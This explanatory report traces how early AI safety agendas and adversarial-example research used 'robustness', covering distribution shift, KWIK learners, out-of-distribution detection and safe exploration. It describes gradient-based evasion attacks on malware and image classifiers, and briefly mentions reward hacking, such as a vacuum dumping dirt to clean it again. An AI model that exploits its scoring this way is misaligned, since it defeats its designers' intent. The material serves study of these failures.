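# Robustness in Early AI Safety Agendas and in Norm-Bounded Adversarial Example Research

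## Changed conditions, deliberate attacks and how distance between inputs is measured

In machine learning, robustness is the ability of a trained system to keep working acceptably when its inputs differ from those it learned from. Researchers have used the word for two different problems. The first is unfamiliar conditions, as when a cleaning robot trained on a factory floor goes to work in an office, where the harsh chemicals it learned to use can do damage. Several lists of open problems in AI safety, published between 2015 and 2017, included the problem of making such a system behave acceptably. The second is whether an image classifier, a program that assigns a label to a picture, gives the same label after somebody alters the picture by a small, mathematically bounded amount. Research on this second problem grew very fast. In *Wild Patterns*, a survey of attacks on learning systems,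 Biggio and Roli (2017) counted more than 150 papers in two years. The discussion below examines how the two research efforts came to use one word for different problems, and whether progress on either has helped with the other.

### One distribution, and two ways to leave it

Suppose a bank wants a classifier that reads handwritten digits on cheques. Its engineers collect pictures of digits, label each with the right answer, and split them into training data and test data. An algorithm adjusts the classifier's internal numbers until its answers match the labels on the training data. The engineers then use the test data, which they held back during training, to estimate how often the classifier will err on new digits.

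That estimate assumes that the examples are independent and identically distributed, or i.i.d. Goodfellow (2018) explains the assumption in *Defense Against the Dark Arts*, the text of a lecture to security researchers. All the training and test examples come from one data-generating distribution, and each is drawn independently of the rest. For the bank, the distribution is the mixture of pens, hands, paper and scanners that produces its digits, with ordinary 7s turning up often and peculiar ones rarely. A 2 percent error rate on a large test set is a good forecast of tomorrow's error rate if tomorrow's cheques come from the same mixture, but may be useless as a forecast if they don't. Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016), in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, called this an "extremely brittle implicit contract", because the condition is hard to check and, in their view, rarely met in practice.

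Distribution shift is a difference between the data a system learned from and the data it receives in use. It can happen without anyone intending harm, such as when the bank buys a scanner that produces darker pictures or opens branches in a country where people put a bar through their 7s. Nobody chose the new digits to be difficult, so the classifier may well classify most of them correctly.

Goodfellow points out that an attacker breaks both parts of the assumption that inputs are independent and identically distributed. A forger who wants the bank to pay 700 on a cheque for 300, for example, looks for unusual shapes that the classifier gets wrong, so the forger's digits are not identically distributed. They are not independent either, because a forger who has found one 3 that passes for a 7 can submit it repeatedly. A low error rate on the test set therefore offers little protection, since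 the forger needs only one of the errors.

Amodei and colleagues built their list around accidents, which they defined as unintended and harmful behaviour arising from poor design. They classed malicious attacks on learning systems as "security", a neighbouring topic they supported but left to others. The distinction depends on where the troublesome input comes from, and it can blur. *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues, 2016) retells an old parable in which the US army trains a neural network to tell Soviet tanks from American ones. In the training pictures, all the Soviet tanks stood in sunshine and all the American ones under cloud, so the network learned to sort pictures by brightness. A change in the weather could then cause an accident. If the Soviets heard about the system and started disguising their tanks, the test data would also shift,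 but through an enemy's deliberate action.

Amodei and colleagues noted that, even without an attacker, a system in training may exploit errors in the learned function that scores its behaviour. They classed this as "reward hacking", meaning the pursuit of a high score in ways the designers did not intend. The system's search for these errors is as thorough as an attacker's would be.

### Average error and worst-case error

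Write $f$ for the bank's classifier, $x$ for a picture, $y$ for its correct label and $p$ for the distribution that produces them. The average error is the chance that a picture drawn from $p$ gets the wrong label:

$$\Pr_{(x,y)\sim p}\,[\,f(x)\neq y\,]$$

For the worst case, let $A(x)$ be the set of pictures that an attacker could submit in place of $x$, all of them still showing the digit $y$. The worst-case error is then

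$$\Pr_{(x,y)\sim p}\,[\,f(x')\neq y \text{ for at least one } x' \in A(x)\,]$$

Under deliberate attack, a classifier fails if it mislabels even one picture in a set of billions. Its error rate can therefore be much higher under attack than under random noise. *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues, 2013) reported such a gap in small networks trained on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. One of these networks mislabelled 1.54 percent of the test digits. It made no errors on training digits with random noise added, where the noise had a typical size of 0.1 per pixel on a scale where black and white are 1 apart. But it mislabelled all of the same digits after changes computed to fool this particular network, even though those changes had a typical size of only 0.065.

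Whether a system should be judged by its average or worst-case performance doesn't depend simply on whether someone is attacking it. Taylor and colleagues had no particular attacker in mind when they asked for guarantees that a system, after some period of learning, "makes zero significant mistakes". They wanted such guarantees because a single mistake is a catastrophe in some uses. The owner of a spam filter faces attacks every day but can accept a filter that performs well on average.

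### Measuring the size of a change

The set $A(x)$ needs a limit. If the forger could replace a picture of a 3 with a picture of a real 7, the answer "7" would be no error. The usual limit is on the size of the change, and the measure of size is a norm. Three of them matter most:

- L0 counts the pixels that change. (Strictly it isn't a norm, because doubling a change doesn't double the count, but the name has stuck.)
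- L2 is the Euclidean length: square the change at each pixel, add up the squares and take the root.
- L-infinity is the largest change at any one pixel.

We can compare three ways of altering a three-pixel image with brightness values of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.9, where 0 is black and 1 is white.

| Change to each pixel | New image | L0 | L2 | L-infinity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0, −0.6 | 0.2, 0.5, 0.3 | 1 | 0.60 | 0.6 |
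| +0.3, 0, −0.4 | 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 | 2 | 0.50 | 0.4 |
| +0.3, +0.3, −0.3 | 0.5, 0.8, 0.6 | 3 | 0.52 | 0.3 |

The smallest change is in a different row under each norm. An attacker with an L-infinity allowance of 0.3 can make only the last change, while one with an L2 allowance of 0.5 can make only the middle one. The choice of norm is therefore a substantive assumption about what the attacker can do.

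The choice of norm also affects how the changes to a real image look. Biggio and Roli describe the typical L2 or L-infinity attack as a faint blur over the whole image. A limit on L1, the sum of the absolute changes, tends to produce salt-and-pepper specks, with a few pixels altered a lot.

None of these measures matches differences in meaning very well. Goodfellow compared distances between MNIST digits and found a 4 and a 9 only 2.83 apart in L2. Adding random noise of up to 0.3 per pixel to a 4 moved it further, by 4.8 in L2, although it was still a 4. L-infinity avoids this problem here, because the noisy 4 is only 0.3 from the original, while the closest pair of different digits is 0.76 apart. Goodfellow took this as an argument against L2 in particular, and added that L-infinity is relevant mainly to recognising objects in pictures. For malware, it makes more sense to ask which ways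 of rewriting a program leave it working.

### The discoveries of 2013

Attacks on learned classifiers are older than the deep learning boom. Biggio and Roli date the field to 2004, when researchers showed that spammers could get past simple filters by misspelling words typical of spam or adding words typical of honest mail. Those filters were linear, meaning they added up a fixed weight for each word. Many people hoped nonlinear classifiers would be harder to evade. In 2013 Nedim Šrndić and Pavel Laskov reported that their most aggressive attack strategy got only 0.025 percent of malicious PDF files past a nonlinear detector. Biggio and Roli argue that the strategy did so poorly because it was suited to linear classifiers, and that nobody had yet tried one designed for nonlinear ones.

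*Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time* (Biggio, Corona and colleagues, 2017), which first appeared in 2013 with Šrndić and Laskov among its authors, describes an attack that follows the gradient, the direction in which a small change to the input lowers the classifier's score fastest. Adding 5 to 10 keywords to a malicious PDF was almost always enough to evade a linear detector. The attack also worked on nonlinear classifiers, including neural networks, though some of these needed an extra term that made the file more like legitimate ones. The distance limit represented the attacker's effort, here the number of keywords added, rather than how visible the change was. When the same team altered a handwritten 3 so that a classifier took it for a 7, they allowed a total change of 19.6 in L1, about the distance between the closest 7 and 9 in Goodfellow's comparison.

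Szegedy's group had a different aim. According to Biggio and Roli, they wanted to understand what deep networks had learned, so they looked for the smallest change to an image that would make a network switch its answer. They expected the background or the shape of the object to change, but the new picture looked the same. For AlexNet, a leading image network of the time, they altered a set of photographs so slightly that people could hardly tell them from the originals, yet the network labelled every one "ostrich". They found such changes for every image they tried, on every network they studied.

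Surprisingly, many of these errors also carried over to other networks, so they were not just accidents of a particular training run. Szegedy and colleagues split the MNIST training set into two halves with no images in common, trained a network on each, and computed changes to digits that made the first network misclassify them. At their original size, these changes caused the second network to err on only 5.9 percent of the digits. Scaled up to a typical size of 0.1 per pixel, they caused 43 percent error, against 2.7 percent for random noise of that size. The group was puzzled that a network could do so well on test images and still have an error close to almost every one of them. They guessed that the errors lie in pockets too improbable for ordinary test data to hit. A year later, in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) pointed out that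 linear classifiers have the same problem, so depth alone could not be the cause.

### What counts as an adversarial example

Szegedy's group named their altered pictures "adversarial examples", and by their definition the change had to be small. *Adversarial examples in the physical world* (Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio, 2016) kept that condition, describing an input "modified very slightly" with the intention of causing an error. Seven months later, OpenAI's *Attacking machine learning with adversarial examples* (2017), which Goodfellow co-wrote, dropped the size condition and defined an adversarial example as any input that an attacker has intentionally designed to cause a mistake.

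Goodfellow, who coined the term "adversarial example" while helping to write the 2013 paper, defended the wider meaning in the 2018 lecture and conceded that the field had no standard one. The lecture includes a phone photograph of an apple in a mesh bag, which a good vision model tagged only as "material". The lecture first presents the photograph as natural but unusual data, and a few slides later as an adversarial example, because Goodfellow had deliberately looked for a setting that would fool the model. The same photograph can therefore illustrate distribution shift or an attack, depending on why someone took it. This definition also includes attacks that fail; if it didn't, the error rate on adversarial examples would always be 100%.

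Biggio and Roli had a more practical objection to the narrow sense. A minimal change is a good test of how sensitive a classifier is, but a real attacker has no reason to stop at the decision boundary. The attacker will keep changing the input, within whatever limits apply, until the classifier is confidently wrong. The narrow sense is still used despite these objections. *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations*, a 2026 paper, opens by defining an adversarial example as a small, well-crafted perturbation of a real one. This report uses "adversarial example" in the wider sense from here on, which is more useful for comparing the two research efforts because it leaves the size of the change as a separate assumption, open to question.

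### The safety lists

*Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (Russell, Dewey and Tegmark, 2016), the earliest of the safety lists, used "robust" very broadly. The article, which *AI Magazine* had printed in 2015, came from researchers at Berkeley, Oxford and MIT and accompanied an open letter with more than 8,000 signatures. It divided robustness research into four branches: proving that a system meets its formal requirements, making sure those requirements are the right ones, keeping intruders out, and keeping people in control once the system is running.

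*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* followed in June 2016, from researchers at Google Brain, Stanford, Berkeley and OpenAI. It named five problems and used the word "robustness" more narrowly, for just one of them, robustness to distributional shift. Safe exploration, which means learning by trial without doing severe or irreversible harm, was a separate problem. That summer the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit concerned mainly with systems far more capable than today's, published a list of eight topics by Taylor and colleagues. MIRI's 27 July announcement, *New paper* (2016), related the list to the Google Brain agenda. Taylor and colleagues described their first topic, recognising when the training data leaves the right answer open, as the same technical challenge as distributional shift. They also judged the i.i.d. assumption "far too strong" for the systems they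 had in mind.

In November 2017, DeepMind's *AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017) introduced a set of small test worlds and sorted safety problems into two kinds. In specification problems, the reward that the agent observes differs from what its designers want. In robustness problems, the two agree, but the agent can still go wrong. The adversaries in robustness problems are other agents in the world, rather than people altering images. *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (2026), which returns to these worlds, describes the relevant one as having other agents who may be friendly, neutral or hostile.

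None of the four documents treats small changes to an image as a separate problem, but *Concrete Problems* thanks Goodfellow for helpful discussions. It also recommends adversarial training, in which a model learns from inputs altered to make it err, as one partial remedy for reward hacking. Eight months after *Concrete Problems* appeared, the OpenAI post described adversarial examples as "a concrete problem in AI safety" that researchers could address in the short term.

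## What the safety lists of 2015 to 2017 asked of a system in unfamiliar conditions

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* describes unfamiliar conditions as those in which a developer trains a model on examples from one probability distribution, $p_0$, and uses it on examples from another, $p^*$. Amodei and colleagues assumed that the developer has plenty of labelled data from $p_0$ and little or none from $p^*$. They still wanted a model that "performs reasonably" on $p^*$, meaning that it often gives good answers there and can detect when its answers are bad, so that it can act cautiously or ask a person.

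Performing well in unfamiliar conditions and recognising when performance is poor are separate demands. A cheque reader that misreads every foreign cheque but flags each one for a clerk fails the first and fully meets the second. Amodei and colleagues cared about the second because errors can otherwise go unnoticed. Some of them had trained speech recognisers on clean recordings and found that the systems transcribed noisy speech badly, with high confidence. A wrong diagnosis made with high confidence never goes to a doctor for review, and an agent in charge of a power grid might overload it after wrongly concluding that a district is short of electricity. A safety check that is itself a learned model, such as one that decides whether a robot's route is clear, may fail just as silently.

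### What a developer can infer without new labels

To say anything about errors on $p^*$, a developer has to assume that something stays the same. The most common assumption is covariate shift: some inputs become more frequent and others rarer, but the right answer for any given input doesn't change. In symbols, $p_0(y|x)=p^*(y|x)$. The developer can then estimate the error on $p^*$ from old labelled data by importance weighting, which counts each old example $p^*(x)/p_0(x)$ times. If $\ell(x,y)$ is 1 when the model errs and 0 when it doesn't, the error in use is

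$$\sum_{x,y} p^*(x)\,p(y|x)\,\ell(x,y)=\sum_{x,y} p_0(x)\,p(y|x)\,\frac{p^*(x)}{p_0(x)}\,\ell(x,y)$$

The right-hand side is an average over $p_0$, from which the developer has labelled examples.

Suppose the bank's digits come from two groups of customers. Group A supplies 90 percent of the training data and group B supplies 10 percent. The classifier misreads 2 percent of A's digits and 20 percent of B's, so its overall error is 0.9 × 2 + 0.1 × 20 = 3.8 percent. The bank then opens new branches, and each group now supplies half the digits. The overall error rises to 0.5 × 2 + 0.5 × 20 = 11 percent, although the classifier's error rate on each group has not changed.

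Importance weighting predicts this rise. Of 1,000 labelled test digits from the old mixture, 900 are from A, with 18 errors, and 100 are from B, with 20 errors. The weights are 0.5/0.9, or about 0.56, for A and 0.5/0.1, or 5, for B. A's 18 errors therefore count as 10 and B's 20 as 100, for a total of 110 in 1,000, or 11 percent. The bank needed to know only the new mixture and needed no labels from the new branches. It can also use the weights in training, so that errors on group B count more.

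The estimate becomes unreliable as the two distributions move apart. If B had supplied only one training digit in 1,000, its weight would be 500, and a test set of 1,000 digits would typically contain only one of B's. The estimated error would be about 1 percent if the classifier read that digit correctly and about 51 percent if it didn't, while the true error would still be 11 percent. Amodei and colleagues warned that the variance of the estimate is very large or even infinite unless $p_0$ and $p^*$ are close.

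If half the new digits come from a group C that the training data never included, $p_0(x)$ is zero for those digits. The weight then requires dividing by zero, and there are no old examples to reweight. Group A's half of the data contributes 1 percentage point of error, but group C's half could contribute anything from 0 to 50 points, and reweighting the old data can't narrow that range. The cleaning robot in *Concrete Problems* faces the same problem when it first encounters an office pet and tries to wash it with soap.

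The covariate shift assumption may also be false. In some countries people write a 1 with a long upstroke, so a picture that was a 7 at the old branches may be a 1 at the new ones. A developer can't detect this from unlabelled pictures, and Amodei and colleagues considered untestable assumptions especially bad for safety because they lead to silent failures. The developer could instead assume that each digit keeps its range of shapes while some digits become more common, so that $p(x|y)$ is fixed and $p(y)$ changes. Assumptions of this sort are often easier to test against unlabelled pictures, but they require a model of how the pictures themselves arise, and such models do even worse when they are wrong.

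Another hope is to choose a family of models rich enough that one member is right everywhere, and therefore best on both $p_0$ and $p^*$. Amodei and colleagues pointed out that even the family of all computer programs might not be enough. With finite data, a learner can only choose among programs up to some length, and the program that describes nature may be longer.

### Assuming less, or predicting only the errors

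Economists have long worked with models that describe only part of a situation, and Amodei and colleagues suggested borrowing from them. In a partially specified model the developer might assume that

$$y=\langle w^*,x\rangle+v,\qquad \mathbb{E}[v|x]=0$$

so the outcome $y$ is a weighted sum of the inputs plus noise $v$ that averages to zero at every input. The noise can otherwise have any form. This is enough to recover the weights $w^*$, and they give the smallest squared error whatever happens to the distribution of $x$. The straight-line relation still has to hold at inputs nobody has observed, though, which is a lot to assume about a group C. Amodei and colleagues left open whether such models could handle complex problems or would be confined to simple ones and very cautious predictions.

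Unsupervised risk estimation tries only to estimate, from unlabelled inputs, how often the model errs, which is a more modest aim than making it answer correctly. This can work with an assumption about how errors relate to one another. Suppose two classifiers for a yes-or-no question are each wrong on a fraction $e$ of inputs, and their errors are independent. They agree when both are right or both are wrong, which happens with probability $(1-e)^2+e^2$. If they agree on 82 percent of inputs, then $e$ is 10 percent (assuming they do better than guessing). If agreement falls to 58 percent on new data, the developer can infer without new labels that $e$ has risen to 30 percent.

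Amodei and colleagues liked this approach because it might still work under very large shifts. When the new data look nothing like the old, the method only has to report that the error is high. Its weak point is the assumption that networks make independent errors. Two networks that misclassify the same images in the same way will agree and so appear accurate, and Szegedy's group had already found that many inputs designed to fool one network also fooled others.

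Engineers can also train a model on many different distributions and hope that if it works well on all of them, it will work well on a new one. One of the paper's authors had found that this worked in speech recognition. The paper still recommended testing such a model on data far from anything in its training, and building it to detect inputs too unfamiliar for it to answer well.

A system that detects unfamiliar conditions could ask a person what to do, but in an emergency there may be no time, and when the output is complicated, like a long transcript, it may be unclear what to ask. It could instead fall back on a cautious policy that is known to keep it within reach of a safe state. An agent that can act could also move closer to a speaker it can't hear, or try a doubtful chemical reaction in a controlled setting first. Amodei and colleagues considered this mostly unexplored. They proposed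 a much smaller experiment, which was to train a speech recogniser on a standard dataset and get it to report sensible confidence on noisy and accented speech, even if the transcripts are poor.

### A tank classifier that asks

Taylor and colleagues concentrated on the second demand and made it stricter. They asked for a system that consults a person when, and only when, its training data leave the right answer open, a problem they called inductive ambiguity identification. Their example was the network that learned to sort pictures of tanks by brightness. (The story is probably folklore. *Detecting Tanks*, a blog post about its origins, quotes a 1992 version that already calls it a "legend" and has the network looking for tanks in a wood.) Nobody could expect a learner to find the right rule from those pictures. Taylor and colleagues wanted a learner that notices that the pictures include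 no Soviet tanks under cloud and asks about such cases.

A Bayesian classifier can do this by keeping a probability distribution over how much the light level matters, which makes its predictions uncertain for any picture where the answer depends on that. This requires the classifier to have a variable for light, and it is difficult to include one for every feature that might matter.

*Knows What It Knows* (Li, Littman and Walsh, 2008) had defined a framework with firmer guarantees, usually shortened to KWIK. The learner starts with a set of possible rules, one of which is true. At each step it receives an input and must either give an answer or output ⊥, meaning "I don't know". If any answer falls outside a set tolerance of the truth, the whole run fails. After a ⊥, the learner sees the correct answer or a noisy observation of it. The learner must keep the probability of failure below a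 chosen limit and the number of ⊥s below a fixed bound.

If the set of rules is finite and the answers are noise-free, the learner can keep every rule that fits the data so far. Taylor and colleagues illustrated this with two rules, tank type and brightness. The four rules below include two combinations of these, added to show the procedure more clearly. All four fit the training pictures, which are in the first two columns of answers.

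| Call the tank Soviet if | Soviet, sunny | American, cloudy | American, sunny | Soviet, cloudy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| it is Soviet-built | Soviet | American | American | Soviet |
| the picture is sunny | Soviet | American | Soviet | American |
| either is true | Soviet | American | Soviet | Soviet |
| both are true | Soviet | American | American | American |

1. A Soviet tank arrives in sunshine. All four rules give the same answer, so the learner says "Soviet".
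2. An American tank arrives in sunshine. The rules disagree, so the learner outputs ⊥ and a person supplies the label "American". The second and third rules are now out.
3. A Soviet tank arrives under cloud. The two remaining rules disagree, the learner asks again, and the answer eliminates the fourth rule.
4. One rule is left, and the learner never asks again.

Every question eliminates at least one rule, so a learner with $|H|$ rules asks at most $|H|-1$ questions. In this example the maximum was three, and the learner needed two.

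The guarantee doesn't involve $p_0$ or $p^*$. Li and colleagues let an adversary choose both the true rule and every input, so a Soviet general could choose each tank the learner sees and the learner would still make no mistakes. The safety lists' material thus included a worst-case guarantee against a deliberate opponent from the start. That guarantee limits which rules the learner considers, but not how far an input can be from a familiar one.

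A KWIK learner may need to ask an enormous number of questions. Suppose the right rule has the form "all of these features are present", with the features chosen from $n$ yes-or-no features. A learner that is allowed to make mistakes can find the rule after at most $n+1$ mistakes, but a KWIK learner may need on the order of $2^{n/2}$ questions. For 100 features, that is at most 101 mistakes compared with about $10^{15}$ questions. Taylor and colleagues noted that efficient KWIK algorithms existed only for simple sets of rules, such as small finite sets or linear rules with few variables. Neural networks are far more complex than these.

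The true rule must also be in $H$. If the army wants a captured Soviet tank with an American crew labelled "American", none of the four rules is right, and the learner may be confidently wrong. MIRI's *Using Machine Learning to Address AI Risk*, the text of a 2016 talk by Jessica Taylor, calls this one of the main problems with KWIK, because no system can hold a hypothesis as detailed as the real universe. Taylor was working on a weaker condition, that $Q(f)\geq P(f)/k$ for every rule $f$, where $P$ is the true probability distribution over rules and $Q$ is the system's own. This means the system gives each rule at least $1/k$ of its true probability. Early results suggested that a system could then avoid catastrophes in at least some settings, though the work was unfinished.

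Taylor and colleagues also considered a standard statistical method, conformal prediction, and judged it insufficient. A conformal predictor outputs a set of labels that contains the right one about 95 percent of the time. For an ambiguous tank it would usually output both labels, which is useful. But in 1,000 decisions the set would leave out the right label about 50 times, and they wanted no significant mistakes. The 95 percent figure also depends on the examples being exchangeable, meaning their order carries no information. This assumption is only slightly weaker than the i.i.d. assumption and fails for much the same reasons.

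### Concepts that leave out strange cases

Asking a person is not always possible, so Taylor and colleagues wanted some systems to err in a safe direction by themselves. MIRI's announcement of the list illustrates the difference between asking and erring safely with a cooking robot that finds the fridge nearly empty and a cat in the kitchen. A robot that identifies ambiguity notices that its training didn't establish whether cats are food, so it asks. A robot with a conservative concept of food assumes that they aren't, because overlooking some food does less harm than cooking a pet.

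It is difficult to say how conservative a concept should be. Suppose a system learns what a screwdriver is from 10,000 screwdrivers and 10,000 other objects, and then has to make one. The simplest rule that separates the two sets may accept a minuscule screwdriver, which is cheap to make but useless. The narrowest rule accepts only the original 10,000 screwdrivers, and the system can't copy any of them exactly, so it can't make anything. Taylor and colleagues wanted something in between and admitted that they didn't know whether "conservative concept" was a well-defined idea.

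This topic is close to research on adversarial examples. Taylor and colleagues observed that if a system searches for the object its classifier rates most confidently as a screwdriver, it will tend to find the classifier's errors, and they cited the 2014 work of Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy as evidence. Taylor's talk used that paper's best-known picture, a panda that a classifier identified with 57 percent confidence, then labeled a gibbon with 99 percent confidence after a tiny change to the image. But the minuscule screwdriver isn't a slightly altered normal one, and no outsider designed it. Taylor and colleagues also didn't expect adversarial training to solve the problem, because it would need correct labels for many weird objects that people find hard to judge, and because the networks of the time still had further errors after such training.

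### Validity, security and the attacker's place

Russell and colleagues had described both kinds of failure more generally. They wrote that a proof that a system is safe has the form "if the environment satisfies assumptions $\phi$, then the behaviour satisfies requirements $\psi$". Validity is the problem of making sure that a system with such a proof doesn't do harm anyway. It can do harm if $\phi$ is false in the real world, as when a guarantee assumes i.i.d. data and the data shift, or if $\psi$ was the wrong requirement. For example, a robot vacuum cleaner told to pick up as much dirt as possible can empty its container on the floor and clean up the same dirt again. For the long term, they wanted research on how a system's learned versions of human concepts would carry over to "radically new contexts", and they found little work on this.

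"Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence" (2015) defines security as preventing intentional manipulation by unauthorised parties. Its examples are mostly from ordinary computer security, such as the Heartbleed bug, intrusion detection and malware analysis, and none is an input designed to fool a classifier. It also raises an unusual long-term concern, that people may need to defend against attacks from "within" a system as well as from outside it, and suggests research on containers for AI systems whose behaviour might be undesirable.

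Near the end of *Concrete Problems*, Amodei and colleagues list security as one of six related problems, alongside privacy, fairness, abuse, transparency and policy. A footnote gives a criminal trying to fool a face recognition system as an example of a security problem, and a criminal training a "smart hacker" to break into a website as an example of abuse. They expect research on all six problems to overlap with research on accidents. However, their $p^*$ is a fixed but unknown distribution, which does not obviously account for someone who studies the model and chooses inputs accordingly.

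Taylor and colleagues, by contrast, discussed disguised tanks and spammers under inductive ambiguity, as cases where the data change in response to the system. They looked to research on adversarial machine learning for guarantees, but expected that applying its techniques to systems that ask questions would take "a fair bit of effort."

### Out-of-distribution detection since 2016

Later researchers mostly worked on the two demands of *Concrete Problems* separately. Benchmarks such as ImageNet-C and WILDS measure how well a model performs on shifted data. The demand that a model know when it performs badly led, within months, to the field of out-of-distribution detection. Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, cited *Concrete Problems* on the danger of confident errors and tested a simple detector. Most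 classifiers end with a softmax, which turns raw scores into positive numbers that add up to 1. The detector treats the largest of these numbers as the model's confidence and flags the input as unfamiliar if that confidence is too low.

Hendrycks and Gimpel scored the detector by AUROC, the chance that a random familiar input gets higher confidence than a random unfamiliar one. Guessing gives 50 percent and a perfect detector 100. Some of their results were:

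| Training data | Unfamiliar data | AUROC (%) | Average confidence on unfamiliar data (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (small photographs, 10 classes) | photographs of scenes | 95 | 72 |
| MNIST digits | random Gaussian noise | 90 | 91 |
| MNIST digits | printed characters | 85 | 92 |
| *Wall Street Journal* text | tweets | 80 | 81 |
| *Wall Street Journal* text | blog posts | 61 | 93 |

The digit classifier was on average 91 percent confident about pure noise, so its confidence could not be read as a probability. The detector still did well, because real digits usually got even higher confidence scores. Detection worked least well on blog posts, whose style is close to that of newspapers. In a footnote, Hendrycks and Gimpel left the detection of adversarial examples to a separate paper, so this work, too, treated unfamiliar inputs separately from attacks.

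*A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) credits the two with naming the field and introducing its method of testing, which uses one existing dataset as familiar data and another as unfamiliar data. Scores rose quickly. In *Enhancing The Reliability of Out-of-distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks* (2017), a modified detector reduced the false positive rate, the share of unfamiliar images accepted as familiar, from 34.7 to 4.3 percent when the threshold was set to accept 95 percent of familiar images.

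The method of testing is much the same today. *Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2026) lists the usual pairs of datasets, such as handwritten digits and pictures of clothes. Researchers now also distinguish "near" from "far" unfamiliar data, though not always by how similar the images are. *Exploiting Local Flatness for Efficient Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) explains that for ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, the division is based on how hard each set has been to detect.

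Amodei and colleagues wanted to know whether a model was performing badly, but the tests measure how well a detector can tell which of two datasets an input came from. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) argues that the detectors don't really identify an input's source either. Most measure a classifier's uncertainty between its own labels, or how unusual the input's features are among those the classifier has learned. A classifier trained on cats and dogs may label an aeroplane a dog with high confidence if the aeroplane has the features that separate dogs from cats.

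In one experiment, a network trained to recognise aeroplanes, cats and trucks was given pictures of dogs. It had never needed to tell a dog from a cat, and a feature-based detector for unfamiliar images reached an AUROC of 53.7 percent, barely better than chance. With 14 networks trained on ImageNet, detectors based on the classifier's output accepted more than 60 percent of unfamiliar images on average. These detectors could also hardly tell unfamiliar images from ordinary ImageNet photographs that show several objects, where the network is rightly unsure which label to give.

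One of their results may be less alarming than it looks. A language model trained on the Multi-NLI dataset to judge whether one sentence follows from another failed to flag more than 95 percent of the examples from another dataset, SNLI. But SNLI poses the same task, and the model may well answer its examples correctly. If so, not flagging them is the right response under the original requirement in *Concrete Problems*, even though the detection test counts it as an error.

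Li and colleagues found that the usual remedies help only partly. One is to measure disagreement among many plausible models, which is close to what a KWIK learner does. As training data accumulate, the plausible models come to agree, even though some inputs remain unlike anything in the data. The tank learner has the same weakness: after its two questions only one rule remains, and it will label a tractor "American" without signalling any uncertainty. Another remedy is to add an "anything else" class, which works when the developer guesses well what unfamiliar inputs will look like. With cups and skyscrapers as examples of "else", a network trained on keyboards and porcupines classed bottles and cans as unfamiliar, but not hamsters or mice.

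Another remedy, outlier exposure, trains the model to be unsure about a large set of unrelated images. This improved the detection of most kinds of new object, but it reduced accuracy by more than 10 percent on altered pictures of familiar objects, because the model had learned to be unsure about too wide a range of images. Here, pursuing the second demand of *Concrete Problems* makes the first harder to meet.

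The hardest test so far uses images that ImageNet mislabelled. For *Fi-ImageNet-1k*, Rozumnyi, Suchánek and colleagues (2026) went through validation images that an earlier project could not assign to any of ImageNet's 1,000 classes. They kept 655 that clearly show something else, such as a Denison barb, an aquarium fish that ImageNet had labelled an electric ray. In earlier tests the unfamiliar images came from other collections, so detectors could use differences in photographic style to identify them. One strong classifier, paired each time with the best of 21 detectors, accepted between 1.2 and 48.2 percent of the unfamiliar images in 11 widely used test sets, but 65 percent of the new ones. Every combination of model and detector that the researchers tried accepted at least 51 percent of the new images. These images had already misled the people who labelled ImageNet, so they are probably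 harder than most unfamiliar images a system would meet by chance.

The best results came from models that compare a picture with written names, including names of things outside the 1,000 classes. The best of these models accepted about 51 percent of the unfamiliar images when a language model supplied plausible outside names, and 6 percent when the researchers supplied the correct names for what the 655 images show. The model can therefore distinguish the barb from the ray once it has the right name. But the researchers could supply the correct names only because they had already identified every unfamiliar object, which a developer preparing a system for an unknown $p^*$ can't do.

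## Safe exploration and the first test environments built for it

Tests of out-of-distribution detection use fixed collections of labelled pictures. A detector that accepts the Denison barb as a ray gets a lower score, but its mistake does no harm and doesn't affect which picture comes next. A robot or software agent, however, can do damage while it is still learning, and its actions partly determine what it sees next.

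Such systems often learn by reinforcement learning. At each step $t$ the agent observes the state of its surroundings, $s_t$, takes an action, $a_t$, and receives a number called a reward. It gradually adjusts its policy, $\pi(a|s)$, which gives the probability of each action in each state, so as to collect more reward. If $\rho$ is the distribution of starting states and $P$ gives the chances of reaching each next state, the probability of an episode, meaning one complete run, is

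$$p_\pi(s_0,a_0,s_1,a_1,\dots)=\rho(s_0)\prod_t \pi(a_t|s_t)\,P(s_{t+1}|s_t,a_t)$$

The agent's policy is part of this formula, whereas the bank's digits come from a distribution that doesn't depend on the classifier's answers. A cleaning robot that never enters the kitchen collects no data about kitchens, so it can't find out whether it was right to stay away. An agent's mistakes can also affect what happens later. A classifier with a 1 percent error rate gets about 99 of 100 pictures right, in any order, but an agent with a 1 percent chance of a fatal mistake at each step has only about a 37 percent chance of surviving 100 steps. A set of labelled images can't represent these problems because it contains no actions.

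### Why trial and error is dangerous

Exploration means taking actions that don't look best on current information, to learn what they do. A common method, epsilon-greedy, picks a random action on a fixed share of steps and the best-known action on the rest. (Epsilon is a probability here, not the size of a change to an image.) Another, R-max, treats actions the agent hasn't tried as if they were good, and neither method includes a way to avoid dangerous ones.

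Suppose a robot takes 100,000 steps, one in ten of them random, and each random action has a 1 in 1,000 chance of destroying it. Its chance of surviving all 10,000 random actions is $0.999^{10000}$, or about 1 in 22,000. A video game can restart after a fatal action, but a helicopter crash can't be undone. Amodei and colleagues warned in *Concrete Problems* that more purposeful exploration could be even worse, since an agent that sticks to a bad plan can do more harm than one that moves at random.

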